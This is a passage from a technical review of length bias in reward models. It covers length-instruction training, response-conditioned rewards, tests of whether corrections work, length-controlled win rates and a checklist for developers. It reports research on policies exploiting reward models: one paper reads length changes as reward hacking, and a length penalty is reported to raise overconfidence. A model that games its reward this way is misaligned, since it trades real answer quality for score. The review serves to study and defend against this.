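A user who asks for fifty words or fewer has already answered the question that ALBM tries to answer from choices, and anyone can check that limit by counting. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that many ordinary requests have no correct length. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages. They therefore train the policy on prompts that state how long the answer may be.

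Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) makes two new preference pairs from each existing pair by putting a word limit in front of the prompt. It skips pairs whose answers differ by fewer than ten words.

| Original pair | Limit that both answers meet | Limit that only the shorter answer meets |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen | Longer answer still wins | Shorter answer now wins |
| Shorter answer chosen | Shorter answer still wins | Shorter answer still wins |

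The longer bread answer still wins if both answers fit within the limit, but the shorter one wins if the limit falls between their lengths, because the longer one then breaks it. The policy's training data therefore contains both rankings of the same two answers, and only the limit in the prompt differs.

Yuan and colleagues derived 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 human-ranked OpenAssistant pairs, then trained with DPO on both sets. Under the rule in the table, the shorter answer is preferred in about 68% of the new pairs, because a limit can only count against the longer answer. LIFT therefore also shifts the data towards short answers, which may affect prompts without a limit.

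The test added a length limit to each AlpacaEval prompt, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit lost automatically. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B.

| Training | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14% |
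| DPO with LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |

The last column, derived from the other two, shows that nearly all the gain came from keeping to the limit. Answers within the limit were only slightly more likely to win after LIFT than before, and for the base version of Llama 3 8B they were no more likely to win.

The middle row shows the fixed penalty that Park and colleagues introduced. To use it, Yuan and colleagues had to reverse the sign of the published length term. The penalty made answers shorter in general but did not teach the policy to fit their length to the request. When Yuan and colleagues tightened the length limits step by step to a tenth of their original size, violations rose to nearly 100% with plain DPO and rose similarly with the penalty, but stayed below 10% with LIFT.

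In a separate run, LIFT also taught Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow minimum lengths more reliably, reducing violations from 19.8% to 3.2%. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the LIFT model kept to every limit.

Yuan and colleagues' results on ordinary prompts are mixed, although they report no loss of quality. On AlpacaEval, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's raw win rate fell from 25.8% to 22.7%, while its length-controlled rate stayed the same. The length-controlled rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and rose by about two points for both base models.

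### Comparing two requests for the same answer

LIFT changes which answer wins, so the policy sometimes learns to prefer the worse answer because it is short enough. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that this can harm a reward model. The reward models they trained on LIFT-style pairs, with both maximum and minimum lengths, quickly learned to follow the limits but judged content worse than models trained without the pairs.

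They had already found that the prompt had little effect on how ordinary reward models ranked answers. They trained six models on OpenAssistant data, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models still scored the same answer higher in at least 85% of pairs. Some of this may be reasonable, because a clear and careful answer can look better even without its prompt. But three of the six models were less accurate than always choosing the longer answer, which was right 59.8% of the time.

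Their own method keeps the answer fixed and changes the request. For a chosen answer $y^{+}$, they write a version of the prompt, $x_1$, with a limit that the answer breaks. The answer should score higher under the original prompt. For a rejected answer $y^{-}$, they write a version $x_2$ with a limit that the answer meets, and here the answer should score higher under the new prompt. The added loss is

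$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^{+})-R(x_1,y^{+})\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(R(x_2,y^{-})-R(x,y^{-})\big).$$

Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so any fixed bonus per word in the score cancels, and favouring long text does not reduce the loss. The model has to compare the answer's length with the limit in the request. It also trains on the original pairs, which keep their labels.

Both parts of the loss are necessary. With only the first, the model learns to lower the score whenever the prompt contains a length limit, even if the answer meets it, and with only the second, it learns to raise the score. In either case, accuracy on following length limits stayed below 50%, and accuracy on content was close to that of an ordinary reward model or lower.

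In this design, chosen answers always break the added limit and rejected answers always meet it, so a model could still reduce the loss partly by recognising good and bad answers without counting words. Adding chosen answers that meet a limit and rejected answers that break one would remove this shortcut.

To test how well a reward model judges content, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice without changing its meaning, making the preferred answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. A model that always chose the longer answer would be right half the time.

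| Base model | Ordinary | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

The gains are large and appear with every base model. The new model's scores also stayed nearly level across rewrites of one answer at three lengths, while the ordinary model's rose with length. It is less clear why the method reduces length bias on prompts that contain no length limit. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model that detects length explicitly can separate it from content, but the original pairs still reward a preference for longer answers.

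This test holds meaning fixed, so it cannot show whether the model still favours longer answers when people prefer them for their extra content. A score that stays level across rewrites is right for the router answer. It may be wrong for the note to holiday guests, where the user wants the extra friendliness, unless the prompt sets a word count.

The method also helped in training policies. With PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, average length was 597 with the ordinary reward, 336 with ODIN and 277 with the response-conditioned reward. The respective win rates against the model before PPO were 40%, 45% and 49%, so even the best policy won fewer than half of its comparisons. A version of the loss for DPO reached win rates of 58% and 64% with the two Llama models, against 46% and 43% for plain DPO.

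In the same DPO tests, LIFT-style pairs lowered the win rate for three of the four models and raised it for the fourth. Yuan and colleagues got more favourable results, but they used other base models and only maximum lengths, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other. Cai and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and their method roughly doubles the number of training pairs.

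### When to let the prompt set the weight

Explicit length limits are the easiest case, because a developer whose users often state them can generate training pairs automatically and check them by counting words, without new human ratings. Keeping the answer fixed and comparing requests seems safer than reversing labels, since it never trains the model to score the worse answer higher.

Most prompts only imply a length, and for these a learned weight is worth trying if the right correction differs between kinds of request, which the re-rated sample can show. If new raters overturn many of the labels that favoured the longer response on factual questions, but few on requests for tutorials, a constant weight will be too weak for the factual questions or too strong for the tutorials. If they overturn similar shares of both, a constant weight should do nearly as well as a learned one, with fewer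 settings to tune.

Gathering the evidence for this decision costs more than building the model. Each kind of request needs 200 pairs in which the longer response was chosen and 200 in which the shorter one was, so five kinds require 2,000 new judgements. A developer who cannot afford that many can start with the two kinds expected to differ most, such as requests for a brief reply and requests for a full explanation.

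The same raters can supply a better training signal for the prompt head. They could state how long an answer should be before seeing any, and the head could be trained to predict those lengths instead of the raters' choices between answers. Any habit of trusting long legal documents would then not affect the weight. The raters could still be wrong about what users want, but they could not mistake an answer's length for effort.

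The natural baseline for the prompt head is a constant weight equal to the average of the learned weights. The head is worth using if, within each kind of request, it preserves more of the endorsed preferences for longer answers than the constant weight does, without restoring the unwanted ones. Where raters cannot check the content, a developer may do better to fix the weight by hand, because every choice the head could learn from may have the same bias.

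## Checking the policy trained on the corrected reward

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks existing answers. Training moves the policy towards answers that the corrected model scores highly, and these may be rare or absent in the test pairs. A correction can therefore do well on held-out pairs and still produce a worse policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

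A test is even weaker if it uses the same answers the developer fitted the correction on, because the fit removes the dependence on length in those answers by construction. The calibration re-tested under best-of-64 passed such a test, even though it made four reward models tend to score longer answers below shorter ones to the same AlpacaEval prompt.

### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no number computed from a fixed collection of answers is enough to determine in every case whether a correction has worked. This holds even if the tester knows everything relevant about each answer: its original score, its corrected score, its length, how confident it sounds and how good it really is. The same correction to the same reward model may improve the policy, shift it to another bias or make it worse, depending on the policy that training starts from.

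To state this formally, let $\tilde R$ be the original score, $M(\tilde R)$ the corrected one and $R$ the true reward. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the optimal policies under a KL penalty for the original and corrected scores. Two changes determine the outcome:

$$\Delta J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R],\qquad \Delta_j=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j].$$

The first is the change in true quality. The second is the change in the average of each spurious feature $\phi_j$ that the correction did not target.

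| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The theorem fixes the test distribution, the rewards, the features, the correction and $\beta$, and constructs four starting policies. The joint distribution of $\tilde R$, $M(\tilde R)$, $R$ and the features in the test set is the same in all four cases, so pairwise accuracy, the reward–length correlation and any other measure based on that distribution are the same too. But one of the four optimal policies is a successful mitigation, one is a contaminated success, one is a bias substitution and one is an overcorrection.

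The construction adds confidence to the earlier linear model, in which the score weights length by $a$ and quality by $w$. Among the starting policy's answers, length has correlation $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with quality. Removing the length term changes true quality by $-\sigma aw/\beta$, as before, and average confidence by $-\rho a/\beta$. With $a=0.5$ and $w=\beta=1$, four starting policies could give these results.

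| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

Both correlations belong to the starting policy, so a test set made of other models' answers contains no information about them.

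This proof shows that test scores can mislead, but not how often they do. An exception is when the test answers come from the starting policy itself and are grouped by prompt. A developer can then, in principle, predict the optimal policy by giving each answer a weight of $e^{R'/\beta}$, where $R'$ is the score used in training. In practice, a few answers soon get nearly all the weight. At $\beta=0.04$, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{25}$, and no sample of practical size contains enough of the most heavily weighted answers.

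Even with the starting policy fixed, pairwise accuracy misses changes in the scale of the scores, which also affect training.

### Measurements that suffice

A second theorem shows that the gap closes if the tester also examines answers from two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. For each policy, the tester needs the average true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature. The signs of the changes in these averages then identify the outcome.

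This half of the result is close to a restatement of the table, since $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$ define the categories. Its practical content is the list of things to measure. The proof needs three technical assumptions:

- Scores and features are bounded on the starting policy's answers, so that the optimal policies and their averages exist.
- No feature on the list is a linear combination of the others in the test set.
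- For almost every test answer, another possible answer differs from it in one listed feature and matches it in the rest.

The last assumption fails for some natural features. For example, a three-word answer has no counterpart of the same length with twenty exclamation marks. Lamparth and colleagues treat their categories as approximations in such cases.

The tester must also meet two harder requirements, which are knowing the true reward and deciding which features are spurious. In practice, the true reward has to come from human judgements or questions with checkable answers. A feature that nobody listed as spurious can change unnoticed, so a good result rules out substitution only among the measured features. Even for those, an average can stay the same while the policy becomes overconfident on some prompts and underconfident on others.

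Measured averages never match exactly, so a developer must decide how large a change must be to count. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a band around zero based on the standard error, such as 1.96 standard errors for 95% confidence. They count a change outside the band in any one feature as substitution, without correcting for the number of features. With five independent features and no real change in any, this rule would raise a false alarm about 23% of the time. They accept these false alarms to miss fewer real shifts.

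### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a substitution in actual training. They ran GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, using prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The policy trained on

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\ell(y)}{100},$$

with $\ell$ in tokens and $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, every run lasted 600 steps, and $\beta$ was 0.02 throughout.

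| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The AUROC is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that its stated confidence carries no information about correctness. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy flips its answer to agree with the user, did not change significantly either.

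Someone who had checked only length and MMLU would have judged this correction successful. The runs without a penalty kept confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the starting model. Since the penalty was the only planned difference between the runs, it caused the damage, at least in this setup, and RLHF alone did not.

It is less certain why the policy became more confident. The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident ones, so optimisation shifts from length to confidence. But hedges take up words, so a penalty would remove some of them even if the reward model gave no higher scores for confidence. Training on the length penalty without the reward model would help to distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also does not show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers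 may have left out the reasoning that led to the right fact.

The penalty was also a fixed number that nobody had matched to the reward model's length bias. At $\lambda=8$, cutting 34 tokens raises the reward by 2.7 points. That is about the average gap between chosen and rejected answers that Fein and colleagues measured for one reward model, though scales differ between models. The results at this strongest setting may therefore be better evidence about crude penalties than about careful corrections. No value between 0 and 4 was tested, and a milder penalty in that range might have done no harm.

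A larger policy may know more, and so might lose less accuracy when it writes briefly. The loss may also be avoidable, since the DIR correction in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's TriviaQA accuracy. However, that test put five worked examples before each question, which probably fixed the form of the answer and made the result less sensitive to how the policy writes by default. The GRPO runs show that a length correction can cause damage that the usual checks miss. We don't yet know how common this damage is, or how large it is in bigger models.

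### Applying part of the correction

When quality falls, the developer needs to know whether the correction was too strong or aimed at the wrong thing. One way to find out is to apply only a fraction $c$ of it,

$$R_c(x,y)=\tilde R(x,y)-c\,\hat g\,\ell(y),$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated credit per unit of length, then train a policy at several values of $c$ and plot true quality against $c$. If some value between 0 and 1 beats no correction at all, the full correction overshot and a weaker one will do. If quality falls from the start and keeps falling, a weaker correction only does less harm.

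In an invented example, the policy writes 400 words on average with the original reward and 200 with the full correction, and length falls evenly in between. If users are best served by $L^*$ words, let true quality at average length $L$ be

$$J = 70-2\left(\frac{L-L^*}{50}\right)^2.$$

| $c$ | Average length | Quality if 350 words is best | Quality if 400 words is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 68 | 70 |
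| 0.25 | 350 | 70 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 68 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 62 | 52 |
| 1 | 200 | 52 | 38 |

The full correction does harm in both cases, so comparing only the first and last rows would not distinguish them. In the first case, the reward model overweighted length, and applying a quarter of the correction fixes this. In the second, the longer answers were like the fuller answer about dense bread, and no fraction of the correction helps.

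A steady fall has other possible causes, though. In the linear model, it occurs whenever the starting policy's longer answers are better, even if users don't value length. Smaller scores can also cause it by weakening training, which is a reason to compare the policies at the same KL divergence. A coarse grid can also miss a narrow peak, so if quality is already lower at 0.25, one more run at 0.1 is worthwhile.

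*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a sweep of correction strengths on a different kind of reward, the score from a frozen critic, which is a network that normally estimates expected reward in PPO. This critic gave short answers higher scores. With no correction, response length fell by 35.2% during training. At three increasing strengths of correction, it changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The paper interprets both the shortening and the lengthening as the policy exploiting the reward, because changing an answer's length does not in itself make it more correct.

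The plot used to choose the regularisation strength must show true quality on its vertical axis, because length can stay level while the reward still depends on it. Even after the correction, score and length had a correlation of −0.26 among correct responses and +0.22 among incorrect ones. The reward still favoured shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones, and these two effects could roughly cancel in the average.

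### Win rates at equal length

Quality usually means a win rate, and a judge who likes long answers will mark down any policy that a correction has made briefer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the length-controlled win rate to correct for this. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The adjustment fits a logistic regression to these judgements:

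$$P(\text{policy wins})=\sigma\left(\theta+\eta\tanh\frac{\ell_{\text{policy}}-\ell_{\text{baseline}}}{s}+\psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's general advantage over the baseline, $\eta$ is the effect of length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh makes the effect of length level off as the length difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

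The adjustment removes much of the reward for verbosity. GPT-4's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The length-controlled rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this gain is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). Weak regularisation of $\eta$ also stops developers from truncating answers on instructions where their model does badly in order to have the losses attributed to length.

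Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable" path from the model to the judgement, but part of length's effect comes from useful content. Suppose a policy matches the baseline in length on half the prompts and wins 50% of those comparisons. On the other half it writes more because the user needs more, and it wins 80%, so its raw win rate is 65%. The regression attributes the whole advantage on the second half to length, and, leaving aside the instruction term, the length-controlled rate is 50%. The figures would be the same if the extra text were padding that fooled the judge equally often.

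Chatbot Arena has its own adjustment, called style control. Users there put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the ranking:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma^{\top}Z\big).$$

In this formula, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models and are unrelated to the KL penalty. The vector $Z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, each divided by the sum of the two values. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

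Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. When the regression included formatting but not length, lists had a coefficient of 0.111, so most of their apparent effect was due to length. With full style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238 in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added controls for tone and emoji. Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also controls for length, formatting and loading time.

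LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute the improvement to length. This error makes a length correction look better than it is. A policy that has lost useful detail can fall in raw win rate while its length-controlled rate stays level or rises. When the two rates disagree, people have to read the answers and decide whether the missing text was useful.

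### What published methods have reported

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 methods, none of which was published with enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation under the second theorem.

| Evidence | Methods |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The policy's quality rose, but the other features needed were not reported | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in the policy's quality | 13 |

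The survey team's own re-test provides the evidence of harm for two of the first five methods, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' feature removal.

No surveyed work measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO runs. The reward-model benchmarks in the survey could not have measured it either, because they all score fixed sets of answers. Some of the twelve methods in the middle row may well have worked without side effects, and the survey team's own standard appeared after most of the methods. Even so, a developer who adopts a published correction cannot assume that it was tested for side effects.

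### An order of checks

The list below starts with the checks that take the least effort. The requirements to use two starting policies, track other features and report the scale of the scores come from Lamparth and colleagues.

1. **Write down the criteria.** Before training, list the length preferences to keep, the features to track and the size of change that will count. Track at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy.
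2. **Test the reward model.** Report accuracy on longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs separately, the share of lost preferences that new raters uphold, the same-prompt correlation, and the spread of scores before and after the correction. If raters uphold most of the lost preferences, go back to the choice of target.
3. **Run best-of-n.** Select answers with the original and the corrected reward, using starting policies from two different model families. If quality drops beyond the noise for either, do not train that policy on the full correction.
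4. **Train short runs.** Use the original reward and several fractions of the correction, with at least three or four seeds each, and compare policies at similar KL divergence.
5. **Measure the policies' answers.** Have people who don't know which policy wrote what compare the answers, and include requests for detail as well as requests for brevity. About 1,100 comparisons fix a win rate to within three points. Add factual questions that the policy answers in its own words, since multiple choice missed the damage in the GRPO runs.
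6. **Report everything together.** Give raw and length-controlled win rates, average length for each kind of request, factual accuracy, confidence and its AUROC, sycophancy, and the plot of quality against $c$. Include the runs that failed.
7. **Decide.** Do not deploy the corrected reward if true quality falls beyond the noise, overall or on requests for detail. Do not deploy it if quality stays level while another bias grows, or if confidence rises as factual accuracy falls. If quality rises but another bias grows too, hold the release until people have judged that bias acceptable, because the next round of training will start from it. If the correction passes with only one of the two starting policies, use it only with that one.
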